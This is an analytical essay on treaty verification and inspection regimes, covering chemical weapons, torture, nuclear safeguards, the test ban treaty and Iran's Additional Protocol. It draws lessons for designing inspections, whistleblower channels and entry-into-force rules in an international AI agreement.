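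Voting rules matter as much as deadlines. The Security Council needed nine votes to start an investigation, whereas the chemical weapons council needs a three-quarters majority to stop a challenge inspection. Under that rule, the fifteen-member Security Council would have needed twelve votes to stop Russia's request in 2022. Only three members voted against it, although some of those that abstained might have joined them if the rule had been different.

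Under such a rule, some unfounded complaints will lead to inspections. That is tolerable if independent experts do the work, because the accused state can use their report to clear its name. Such inspections would be much harder to defend with a commission like the one Russia proposed, whose members would have included the accuser and one of the accused.

### Why states accept duties but refuse individual complaints

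The Convention against Torture requires much more of a person who comes forward under its opt-in procedure for individual complaints (Article 22) than under its opt-out procedure for inquiries (Article 20). A person who complains under Article 22 must claim to be a victim, give her name and normally have tried domestic remedies first. The convention's committee sends the complaint to the government, which has six months to reply. The committee later gives its views on whether the state broke the convention.

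The committee can open an inquiry under Article 20 based on reliable information from anyone, even if the source does not name a victim. A state that has not used its right under Article 28 to refuse inquiries can still refuse inspections, because the committee needs the government's agreement to visit the country.

The United States ratified the convention in 1994. It did not opt out of inquiries, and it accepted complaints from other states that had done the same, but it refused individual complaints. It also accepted state complaints and refused individual ones under the civil and political rights covenant. Governments almost never bring formal human rights complaints against each other, because doing so damages relations and invites a complaint in return. A government therefore risks little by accepting state complaints, but more by accepting complaints from individuals, who don't have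 these reasons to hold back.

The American refusal also fits how the United States joined these treaties. The Senate approved them on the understanding that their main provisions were not self-executing, meaning that people could not rely on them in American courts without further legislation. The government held that American law already gave people adequate protection. If people could complain to an international committee, the committee could question American court decisions or practices such as the death penalty, and the Senate would lose some of the control it had kept.

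Other states refuse for different reasons. Britain has not joined the protocol that allows individual complaints under the covenant, but people in Britain can take similar complaints to the European Court of Human Rights. An assessor should therefore check what other procedures are open to an individual before drawing strong conclusions from a refusal.

### A channel for whistleblowers

In an AI agreement, the closest thing to an individual complaint would be a report from someone who works on the technology. The rules of Article 22 would suit such a whistleblower badly. Complainants must be victims, and an engineer who reports a secret training run is usually only a witness. If she had to try her own country's courts first, the government would learn what she knew before the inspectors did. If she also had to give her name and the agency had to forward her complaint, the government could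 identify and punish her.

The inquiry procedure in Article 20 is a better model because reliable information from any source can start it. The agency would compare the engineer's report with declarations, chip sales and satellite images instead of ruling on it, and would send inspectors if the evidence supported the suspicion.

A report should be enough to start an inspection but never enough to prove a breach, because some reports will be mistaken and a rival government could plant false ones. In an invented example, ten of 1,000 data centres are hiding prohibited work. Insiders report five of the ten, and the agency also receives false reports about 20 of the other 990. Only one report in five is then correct, far too few to support a finding of breach, but the agency could catch half the violations by inspecting just 25 sites.

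A state cannot entirely refuse a whistleblower channel, because whistleblowers can act without their government's permission. The treaty can also require the agency to follow up credible reports and forbid states from punishing the people who make them. Both rules should be compulsory, because a government with something to hide would be the most likely to opt out.

Drafters should also be careful with confidentiality clauses from older treaties. Article 6(2) of the nuclear material convention excuses a state from providing information that its national law forbids it to communicate or that would jeopardise its security. A similar clause in an AI agreement would invite governments to argue that secrecy laws override the protection of whistleblowers. A clause to prevent this might read:

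> The Agency shall examine every credible report of a breach, whatever its source, and shall not disclose who made it. No party may punish a person for making such a report in good faith, or allow an employer to do so. No contract or secrecy law is a defence to a breach of this article.

A government might reasonably object that this would let an employee send the agency military secrets unrelated to the agreement. The clause could limit protection to information about suspected breaches and require the agency to return or destroy anything else. Enforcement is a more serious weakness, because a government that controls its courts and police can jail the engineer on another charge, whatever the treaty says. The agency should therefore accept anonymous reports, and willing states could offer asylum to people who have to leave their country.

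### Choosing the rule for each procedure

Drafters can make a procedure compulsory, opt-out or opt-in, or leave it out of the treaty.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main drawback | Best use in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Every party faces the same checks | Some states may refuse to join | Fact-finding and protection of whistleblowers |
| Opt-out | Applies to governments that do nothing | Powerful states may opt out | Court rulings on breaches |
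| Opt-in | Puts off few states | States with most to hide stay out | Individuals' claims for compensation |
| None | Leaves less to negotiate | Disputes depend on political pressure | Disputes over minor duties, such as sharing research |

A practical reason to make the court optional is that an AI agreement that insisted on it might lose states whose data centres most need inspection. China, India and the United States have all refused the court in the nuclear terrorism convention. Inspectors can still work in these states if they opt out of the court. The opt-out should be reciprocal, as in Article 17(3), so that a state that refuses the court cannot use it against others.

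If the agreement has no compulsory court, someone else must confirm a breach before other parties suspend a limit. A council of the parties could do this by a two-thirds majority, based on the agency's report, with neither the accused nor the accuser voting. Governments would still vote partly for political reasons. To limit this, the agency should send its factual report to every party before the vote, and the council should have no power to withhold it.

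Fact-finding should be compulsory. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions provided for a commission to investigate serious violations of the laws of war, but only between states that had opted in. The commission has existed since 1991, and more than 70 states have accepted it, but it did not begin its first investigation until 2017, after an explosion killed a paramedic in eastern Ukraine. Even then, it acted at the request of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, outside the protocol's own complaint procedure.

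Long disuse can be a sign that a procedure has no effect in practice. The convention on racial discrimination has had a compulsory procedure for complaints between states since 1969, but no state used it until 2018. A procedure might also go unused because it deters breaches, though this is hard to believe where breaches are well documented and governments still do not complain.

Warning signs are clearer in the text of the treaty. An assessor should be suspicious if the accused state or its allies can block the opening of a case, if a complainant must complete several steps with no time limits, or if nobody has the job of collecting evidence. An assessor can also check the agency's budget. A whistleblower channel needs secure communications and staff who can assess a technical report in the right language, and it will probably not work if the budget has no money for them.

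Practice complaints would test the procedure before a real dispute. Each year the agency could send itself an invented report about a site whose operator has agreed to take part, and measure how long inspectors take to reach the computer logs. If they take three weeks and operators routinely delete logs after two, the procedure has failed, no matter how many states have accepted it.

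## Keeping national conditions from narrowing inspections

Even if a treaty forbids all reservations, inspectors can get less access than its text provides, because each party writes its own domestic law governing inspections. The United States used domestic law to limit access under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1984 Vice President George Bush took a draft of the convention to Geneva that allowed challenge inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, but in 1998 Congress gave the President a right to refuse them.

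### The Senate's conditions

In September 1996, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations recommended approving the convention with 7 conditions and 11 declarations, in *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. When the full Senate voted in April 1997, the number of conditions had grown to 28. Supporters and opponents had agreed on these and dropped five "killer" conditions that would have stopped the President from ratifying, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, and eight changed votes would have denied it the required two-thirds majority.

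In Condition 1 of its 1997 resolution, the U.S. Senate claimed that it could attach reservations despite Article XXII. The next day, Clinton certified in his *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the other parties had received notice of the condition. Because the Senate asserted this right without using it, the condition did not itself change any American duty.

Condition 17 matters more for future agreements. It records the Senate's view that American negotiators should not accept any clause that stops the Senate from attaching reservations, and that the Senate should not approve such a clause again. This does not bind later senators, but opponents of a ban on reservations in an AI agreement would probably cite it.

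Two other conditions directly affected inspectors. Condition 18 required the President to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. Condition 28 required a warrant for any inspection the site's owner did not consent to.

The Senate was stricter with other countries. In condition 10, it said that the convention serves American interests only if all parties comply strictly, as "measured by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply". Condition 13 requires the President to urgently seek a challenge inspection of any party he determines is violating the convention in a way that threatens American security.

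### What the 1998 act added

In October 1998, eighteen months after the United States ratified the convention, Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The act repeated the rules on samples and warrants. It also added concentration thresholds and a presidential power to refuse inspections, neither of which was among the Senate's 28 conditions. An assessor who had read only the ratification documents would have missed both additions, so assessors should check a state's laws again some time after it joins.

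| Rule in the act | Effect on inspections |
|---|---|
| The President may refuse any inspection that may threaten national security | Can prevent access altogether |
| No sample may leave the country for analysis | Rules out foreign laboratories |
| Low concentrations of some chemicals are exempt from reports and routine inspections | Removes some plants from the system |
| Without the owner's consent, the government needs a warrant | Can delay or prevent access |
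| An FBI agent accompanies each team, but environmental and workplace safety officials may not | Little, and it reassures owners that inspectors are not looking for other offences |
| Owners can claim compensation from the United States for stolen trade secrets | None on access |
| Obstructing an authorised inspection carries a civil fine of up to $25,000 a day | Helps inspectors |

The refusal power is the most serious of these rules. While the bill was still before Congress, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that this power directly contradicted the duty to accept challenge inspections. The provision begins "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", so a President could not properly use it to hide a weapons plant. But the act does not require the President to give reasons, offer inspectors anything in return or report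 the refusal to Congress. The President's annual report must describe inspections that other countries have disrupted or delayed, but it need not list those the President has refused.

The American thresholds exempt any substance with less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical. These schedules list chemicals that have civilian uses but can also be used as weapons or to make them. The convention left its parties to agree on such limits, and in 2000 they settled on 30 per cent for Schedule 3 and most of Schedule 2. The American limits were therefore acceptable for most Schedule 2 chemicals but far too high for Schedule 3.

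Triethanolamine, for example, is a Schedule 3 chemical found in cosmetics that can also be used to make nitrogen mustard. A plant that produces 1,000 tonnes a year of a mixture containing 75 per cent triethanolamine makes 750 tonnes of the chemical. The convention provides for routine inspections above 200 tonnes, but the act exempts this plant. The exemption covers only routine inspections, so the plant could still face a challenge inspection, but the President could refuse it.

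An owner may refuse consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason". For a routine inspection, the government then needs an administrative warrant, which a judge must promptly issue if the site was properly selected and the inspection is within certain limits. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law.

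Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the Executive Council stops it, but the act lets a single judge stop it for lack of evidence, even though the inspection is meant to find that evidence. The government under suspicion must also apply for the warrant itself, and it may not argue strongly for it.

One provision of the act shows how to avoid these conflicts. It keeps inspectors away from research, pricing and personnel data, but begins "Unless required by the Convention". If the refusal power, the sample ban and the thresholds had begun with the same words, the treaty would have overridden them.

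### What inspectors lost, and who copied the rules

In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2001 review of the convention's first four years, Tucker called the refusal power the most damaging of the American exemptions and wrote that India and Russia had taken steps to copy them.

India's own statute supports this. According to extracts published by the Government of India, Section 4 lets the central government deny an inspection of a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility" if it considers the inspection against India's national security or economic interests, and Section 19(7) bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

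India's refusal power covers fewer places than the American one but allows more reasons for refusing. Those places matter most, because they are plants designed, built or used since 1946 to make chemical weapons or fill munitions with them. The act's own schedule, the Government of India's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, includes the duty to give inspectors access to these plants. India had admitted to having chemical weapons and finished destroying them under inspection in 2009, so the power does not seem to have done much harm. The evidence on Russia is weaker, because Tucker names no Russian law.

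The sample ban affects how far other countries can trust a result. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for student delegates, explains that the convention's organisation relies on designated laboratories, which must take part in proficiency tests to keep their status. At least two of these laboratories must analyse any sample that leaves the site. The verification annex, reproduced by the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also protects samples that inspectors carry through other countries.

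Under the American rule, both laboratories would have to be in the United States. Some American laboratories have held the designation, so the analysis is possible. But Congress would hardly have accepted two Russian laboratories' analysis of a sample from a Russian plant.

Inspectors also lost access in ways largely unrelated to the three exemptions. According to Tucker, American officials drew plant site boundaries so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm the absence of prohibited chemicals. The companies were generally willing to compromise, but the officials were not, and the organisation responded by inspecting the same firms repeatedly. Elsewhere, host governments gained the right to keep recording equipment that they said still held unrelated data, and to copy everything in inspectors' notebooks and laptops before the inspectors left.

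The United States also declared its chemical industry three years late, in May 2000, partly because Congress was slow to pass the act. Inspectors could not make routine visits to American companies until then, so European companies received a large share of the inspections. In 1999 the European states refused to accept any more until the United States complied. Iran was also late and, according to Tucker, was glad to use the American delay as an excuse.

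Tucker favoured stronger inspections, and his account does not prove that American law caused other governments' restrictions. Many of those governments had their own secrets to protect. But the European refusal shows that other parties may respond to a state's non-compliance by cooperating less.

### How a challenge inspection works

The time limits for a challenge inspection are in Article IX of the convention and Part X of its verification annex.

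| Step | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | None | A party names the site and the suspected breach, and gives the information behind its suspicion |
| Council vote | 12 hours after the request | The Executive Council can stop the inspection if 31 of its 41 members agree. The accuser and the accused do not vote |
| Notice | At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The organisation tells the inspected state which site the team will visit |
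| Watching the exits | Within 12 hours of arrival | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Perimeter | Up to 72 hours after arrival | The two sides negotiate the boundary. If they cannot agree, the inspected state's version applies, but it must include the whole area requested |
| Access | Within 108 hours of arrival | Inspectors enter under managed access |
| Inspection | Up to 84 hours | The team works on site, for longer if the inspected state agrees |
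| Report | 30 days | The Council considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right |

An inspected state can therefore have five days between learning of the site and admitting the team. This may be acceptable for chemicals, because traces can remain in pipes and soil after a hurried clean-up, but it would be far too long for computer logs.

Managed access begins with a negotiation over what inspectors will see. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also limit inspectors to some of the buildings, which they choose at random. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

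Part X also deals with the two main American concerns. A state must give inspectors the greatest possible access, taking into account its constitutional rules on searches and property. During managed access, it may also take the measures needed to protect national security. It may not use either provision to conceal a breach. A state can therefore cover a secret aircraft in a hangar, but it cannot keep the inspectors out of the country.

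### Why no state has requested one

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997. In the early years the United States publicly accused Iran of continuing to make chemical weapons, but did not ask for an inspection there. Tucker did not know why, but suggested that Washington did not want to reveal its intelligence or feared that Iran would demand an inspection in return. Condition 13 did not force the President to act, because it applied only if he made a formal determination.

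An accuser also risks embarrassment. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find conclusive evidence, such as undeclared munitions. A government that had hidden its weapons well could cite the inspectors' report as proof of its innocence. The American power to refuse inspections made the problem worse, since a state challenged by the United States could claim the same right.

Some governments have tried to make challenge inspections harder to request. China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia argued that a state must first exhaust every form of consultation, which the convention does not require. A request also looks more hostile with each year that passes without one, so governments want stronger evidence before making it.

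States have also found other ways to investigate. In Syria, the organisation sent fact-finding missions to look into reported attacks and a separate team to resolve gaps in the government's declarations. These methods were less confrontational but depended more on Syria's cooperation.

An AI agreement could avoid some of this by making short-notice inspections routine. The agency could carry out a fixed number each year, choosing some sites at random and others from intelligence or whistleblowers' reports, without disclosing how it chose each one. A visit would then not amount to an accusation, and no government would have to request it openly.

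### Security exclusions in nuclear safeguards

The United States has a much broader security exclusion in its agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. This exclusion does less damage because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States keep nuclear weapons, while states without them must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use.

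After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. In 1997 the agency's board approved a Model Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The United States signed its own version in 1998, which entered into force in 2009. It contains almost all of the model text, but Article 1 excludes access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them.

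| | United States | State without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for accepting safeguards | A voluntary offer | A duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| What they cover | Civilian facilities that the United States makes eligible | All nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Security exclusion in the protocol | Yes, and the United States decides when it applies | None |
| Managed access | Yes, including for national security | Yes, for safety, trade secrets and information that could help others build weapons |
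| Limit on managed access | The United States can use the exclusion instead | It must not prevent the agency from gaining credible assurance that nothing is undeclared |

A state without nuclear weapons can take material out of safeguards for a military use that is not a weapon, such as a submarine reactor, but must first make an arrangement with the agency. Under the model protocol, a state that cannot provide access to certain places must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency without delay, at a nearby location or by other means.

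The American exclusion does little harm to the agency's work. Inspectors do not need to show that the United States has no nuclear weapons, since everyone knows it has them. The United States accepted its protocol mainly to encourage other states to accept theirs, and to show that it would put its civilian industry under some of the same burdens.

Under an AI agreement that limited every party's training runs, a state allowed to exclude activities of national security significance could exclude a military training run that broke the limit, and inspectors could not tell whether it had done so. Drafters should therefore not copy the American wording into an agreement with equal duties. If the leading AI powers insist on unequal duties, the agreement should state them openly, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

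### An exemption the agency had to tighten

States with very little nuclear material have had their own exemption since the 1970s. The small quantities protocol suspended most of the detailed safeguards rules for a state that had no nuclear material in a facility and whose holdings were below certain limits, such as ten tonnes of natural uranium. These states did not have to send the agency an initial inventory, and in practice it did not inspect them. This saved money, because most of them had almost nothing to inspect.

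The arrangement was weak because the agency had to take a state's word that it qualified. Ten tonnes of natural uranium is also the amount the agency treats as significant, meaning it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made from it. In 2005 the agency's board changed the standard text. States now have to send an initial report, tell the agency as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility, and let inspectors visit. A state that has a facility or plans to build one no longer qualifies.

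The board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one. Each had to agree to the change, and some resisted for many years. Saudi Arabia kept the old protocol while it was building a research reactor, and did not ask to end it until 2024.

An AI agreement will probably need a similar exemption, since it would be wasteful to inspect a country with only a few hundred advanced chips. But chips are easier to buy than reactors are to build, and a state could go from a few hundred to many thousands within months. Every exempt state should report its chips when it joins and again before any large purchase, and the agency should be able to check these reports. The agreement should also let a majority of the parties lower the exemption threshold for everyone, so the agency doesn't have to persuade exempt states one at a time to accept the change.

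### The case for national conditions

Supporters of national conditions point out that a constitution limits what a government can promise. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. An American court could block an inspection that ignored it, even if the treaty clearly allowed the inspection. A warrant procedure can prevent this. The administrative warrant for routine inspections does so reasonably well, because the judge checks how the organisation selected the site and does not require evidence of a crime.

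The rule on challenge inspections is harder to defend. A court might require probable cause because the inspectors would be looking for evidence of wrongdoing. But Congress also forbade the government to make contractors give up constitutional rights for purposes related to the convention, which removed one way of reducing the problem. An AI agreement could require states to make consent to inspections a condition of any licence to run a large data centre. Some courts might still object, so each state should seek a ruling before joining if its legal system allows it.

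Companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, because a chemical sample can reveal how a plant makes its product. Inspectors could protect these secrets by setting their instruments to report only whether listed chemicals are present. The American scheme for compensating owners also helps, without restricting inspectors' access.

Military sites are the hardest case. An inspector who sees only the outside of a covered object may still learn its size, and a government may not trust a team that includes nationals of a rival. The convention lets states reject individual inspectors in advance, which partly addresses this concern. But a state that could keep inspectors out of all its military sites could hide prohibited work at any of them.

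Some defenders of the American exemptions would also argue that the convention was better off with a reluctant United States than without it. The ratification vote was close enough to make that argument plausible for the Senate's conditions, and Tucker says that the Clinton administration accepted the legislation as part of a deal to secure ratification. But the deal gave the Senate what it wanted through statutes that the other parties to the convention had no part in writing. If an exception had been negotiated in the treaty, those parties could have asked for something in return.

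### Writing the remedies into the text

Tucker proposed that Congress repeal the exemptions or, if it would not, that the President promise not to use the refusal power while in office. The President could make such a promise quickly, but it would not bind the next President. An AI agreement can address the same problems in its own text.

| National rule | Remedy | Use in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
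| Refusal on security grounds | Managed access, with no right to refuse entry | The operator covers unrelated equipment, but inspectors can count every advanced chip |
| Ban on samples leaving the country | Analysis on site | The agency's own computer checks logs in a sealed room and reports only whether they match the declaration |
| Reliance on the inspected state's laboratories | Laboratories that the parties have agreed in advance | If the result is disputed, two laboratories in other countries examine a sealed copy of selected logs |
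| National thresholds | Thresholds fixed in the treaty | States may inspect more sites than the treaty requires, but not fewer |
| Warrants and other procedures | A deadline that domestic proceedings do not extend | The operator preserves all logs from the moment of notice |
| Any other limit on access | A duty to offer another means of proof | The state supplies power records or lets inspectors re-run part of a computation |

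Companies will resist sending even a sealed copy of their logs abroad, so on-site analysis should settle most cases. For that, the agency has to trust its computer after the machine has been in a building that the inspected state controls. Inspectors should therefore bring the computer with them, and both sides should be able to examine one of the same design beforehand.

The duty to offer another means of proof is the easiest to abuse. A state could offer a tour of the car park and claim that it had done its best. The agency should therefore decide whether an offer is adequate, and there should be a consequence if it is not. A clause might read:

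> A party may limit what inspectors see in order to protect secrets unrelated to this Agreement, but it may not refuse them entry. If it withholds anything they ask to see, it shall offer another means of proof within 24 hours. If the Agency finds this inadequate, it shall report the site to all parties as unverified. No national law, court order or security decision extends these deadlines.

An "unverified" finding does not prove a breach, and a state with a real secret may sometimes have to accept such a finding. To stop states from using it as an easy way to avoid inspection, the agreement could suspend imports of advanced chips to the site's operator until inspectors have resolved the question. The countries that make the chips would have to enforce the suspension, so it would be much less effective against a state that makes its own.

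## Dealing with states that sign but do not ratify

An inspection clause does not bind a state that signs the agreement but never ratifies it. SIPRI's *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2022) lists 23 states that had signed but not ratified the 1967 Outer Space Treaty as of January 2022, and ten that had done the same with the 1963 Partial Test-Ban Treaty. This does little harm to either treaty, because few of these states launch satellites and none tests nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would suffer much more if a state that had not ratified it held a large share of the world's advanced chips.

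### What a signatory owes

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This interim duty lasts until the state has "made its intention clear not to become a party".

Suppose an AI agreement caps the size of training runs and requires states to declare their chips and admit inspectors. A state that has only signed does not have to declare its chips or let inspectors in. It can probably keep buying chips too, since it could still comply after ratifying. But a model trained far above the cap would still exist after ratification, so Article 18 may forbid that training run, which is the most harmful of these acts. However, the article gives other states no means of detecting the run.

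A similar duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". A state that has ratified the test ban treaty could argue that thirty years of delay have released it from this duty. The state probably still has the duty of a signatory, but the text does not settle the point.

Drafters can reduce the doubt by listing the acts that would defeat the agreement's purpose. The five permanent members of the Security Council did something similar for the test ban treaty in September 2016, when they jointly stated that a nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

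### How the United States ended the duty

President Clinton's administration signed the Rome Statute on 31 December 2000, the last day for signing. On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, an under secretary of state in the next administration, wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and so had "no legal obligations arising from its signature". The United States used almost the same words to end its duties under the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had signed in September 2013. President Trump announced that decision in April 2019, and the Secretary-General received the US letter in July.

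Journalists called this "unsigning", but both signatures remain in the depositary's lists, with the letters in the notes, where an assessor who reads only the column of dates would miss them. A later American government could still ratify either treaty.

The letters took effect without a notice period, a vote or a statement of reasons. A party to the test ban treaty would have to give six months' notice before withdrawing, whereas a signatory could send a letter one day and test a weapon the next. An AI agreement could require signatories to give notice too.

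A signatory still has the duty if it fails to ratify the treaty, even if its legislature votes against ratification. After the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, the Clinton administration told other governments that the United States would continue to meet its obligations as a signatory. No later administration has sent a letter like Bolton's about that treaty.

### The nine states missing from the test ban treaty

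The negotiators of the test ban treaty wanted every state with a plausible route to the bomb to join before the ban took effect. They therefore required ratification by the 44 members of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva negotiating forum, that had nuclear power or research reactors, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing today.

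| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Signed, ratified in 2000 and revoked the ratification in 2023 | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Some lists still name only eight because they leave out Russia.

In October 1999, the US Senate voted 48 to 51 on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, short of the 67 votes needed for approval. Russia later revoked its own ratification because the United States had not ratified, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In a declaration published by Japan's Foreign Ministry, the next conference of states that support the treaty regretted the withdrawal of ratification "by one Annex 2 State".

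The CTBT cannot enter into force until all 44 named states have ratified it, and fewer of them are ratifiers now than in 2012. *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, counted 157 ratifications, 36 of them from the named states. The total has since grown by 22, but the number from the named states has fallen to 35. Indonesia was the last named state to ratify, in February 2012. The rule may be part of the reason for the lack of progress, since each missing state can say that its own ratification would change nothing while others are still missing.

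### What works without entry into force

The treaty's signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to build the monitoring network before the treaty entered into force. The commission has installed stations around the world and runs them provisionally. The table uses figures for the end of 2025 from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the commission's own account of its work.

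| Facilities | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations, which listen for sound under water | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations, which pick up very low sounds in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive material | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | 14 |
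| Total | 337 | 307 |

The only station certified in 2025 was in China, which has not ratified the treaty. A government may accept sensors before it accepts inspectors because sensors reveal less and also record earthquakes.

The arrangement still depends on goodwill. Of the 89 countries that host facilities, 50 have signed an agreement with the commission on their status, and 42 of those agreements are in force. When Colombia and Guatemala ratified the treaty, they declared that they would owe no money under it until it entered into force, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

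The commission can still only rehearse on-site inspections. It chose Namibia to host a full field exercise in 2026, the first since 2014. Even with the nine missing ratifications, each real inspection would need approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council. Iran and Lebanon have objected to sharing a regional group with Israel, and both predicted that this would make the council extremely difficult to form.

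### The dispute over secret tests

In February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used "decoupling", setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China called the claims "outright lies", according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

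Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, then added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nor, China's test site, and that it matched neither mining nor an earthquake. Robert Floyd, who runs the monitoring network, replied that its station there had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart. He said the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*.

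Floyd's answer does not clear China, since a well-muffled explosion might look exactly like this, but it also gives the accusation little support. The United States has not published enough for outsiders to check the accusation. Inspectors could have drilled at the site and looked for radioactive traces.

The two sides may also disagree about what the treaty bans. Its first article, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, told NPR that China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions. Daryl Kimball maintains in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand it to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction.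 An AI agreement that banned "frontier training" without defining it would invite the same disagreement.

When Kimball spoke in October 2026, nobody had independently confirmed the accusations, and Trump had threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites until the treaty enters into force. The United States is also working on its own detection methods. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary explosives that should make muffled tests easier to spot. Better sensors would leave fewer events unexplained, but a government could still dispute what they show.

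### Iran's Additional Protocol

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA has been in force since 1974. Iran signed an Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003 but has never ratified it. The protocol extends inspectors' access beyond declared sites.

Iran has applied the protocol twice, from December 2003 to February 2006 and from 16 January 2016 to 23 February 2021. A footnote in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes Iran's application in the earlier period as voluntary, while the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says that Iran "provisionally implemented" the protocol in that period. A state can drop a voluntary measure at any time, but provisional application creates a legal duty until the state ends it.

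While the protocol applied, it gave inspectors access that the older agreement did not. In 2020, after Iran and the agency reached an understanding about two suspicious locations, inspectors visited one of them under the protocol and took environmental samples, according to Crisis Group. They were due to visit the other later the same month.

| Date | What happened | What inspectors lost |
|---|---|---|
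| February 2006 | Iran stopped applying the protocol after the IAEA's board decided to report it to the Security Council | Visits beyond declared facilities, until 2016 |
| February 2021 | Iran stopped applying it again, along with extra monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal and a rule on early notice of new facilities | Updated declarations, visits to undeclared locations, centrifuge workshops and early designs |
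| June 2025 | Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation | All access at first, and the bombed sites ever since |
| November 2025 | Inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, but Iran ended the agreement on how inspections would resume | The agreed procedure for returning to the remaining sites |
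| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked again | All access, until a visit to the Bushehr power plant in June |
| June to November 2026 | Iran admitted inspectors only to Bushehr | Every other declared facility |

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. In its latest report, dated 13 November, the agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that a few days later the agency's head told the board that the quarter's only inspections had been at Bushehr. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The agency does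 not know where that uranium is now.

The losses of 2021 and 2025 have different legal causes. Iran had a fairly good argument for ceasing to apply the protocol in 2021, because it had never ratified it, although the agency says the halt conflicts with Security Council resolutions. Iran cannot make that argument about the 1974 agreement, and in 2025 it instead told the agency that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but insists that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

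Ratifying the protocol would not have guaranteed access, since Iran has kept inspectors out of sites covered by an agreement it ratified half a century ago. But ratification would have made the 2021 halt a plain breach of the protocol, which might have brought Iran heavier consequences. The agency had already lost track of Iran's centrifuge production more than four years before the bombing began, and it could not now work out how many machines Iran has just by returning to the bombed plants.

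### Choosing what brings the agreement into force

Drafters can make a treaty's entry into force depend on ratification by a set number of states, by named states, or by states that together account for a given share of the activity it regulates.

The simplest rule is that a treaty enters into force after a set number of ratifications, and this can put pressure on states that hesitate. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65. Once it had them, it was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States, which ratified four days earlier and so gained a seat on the first Executive Council.

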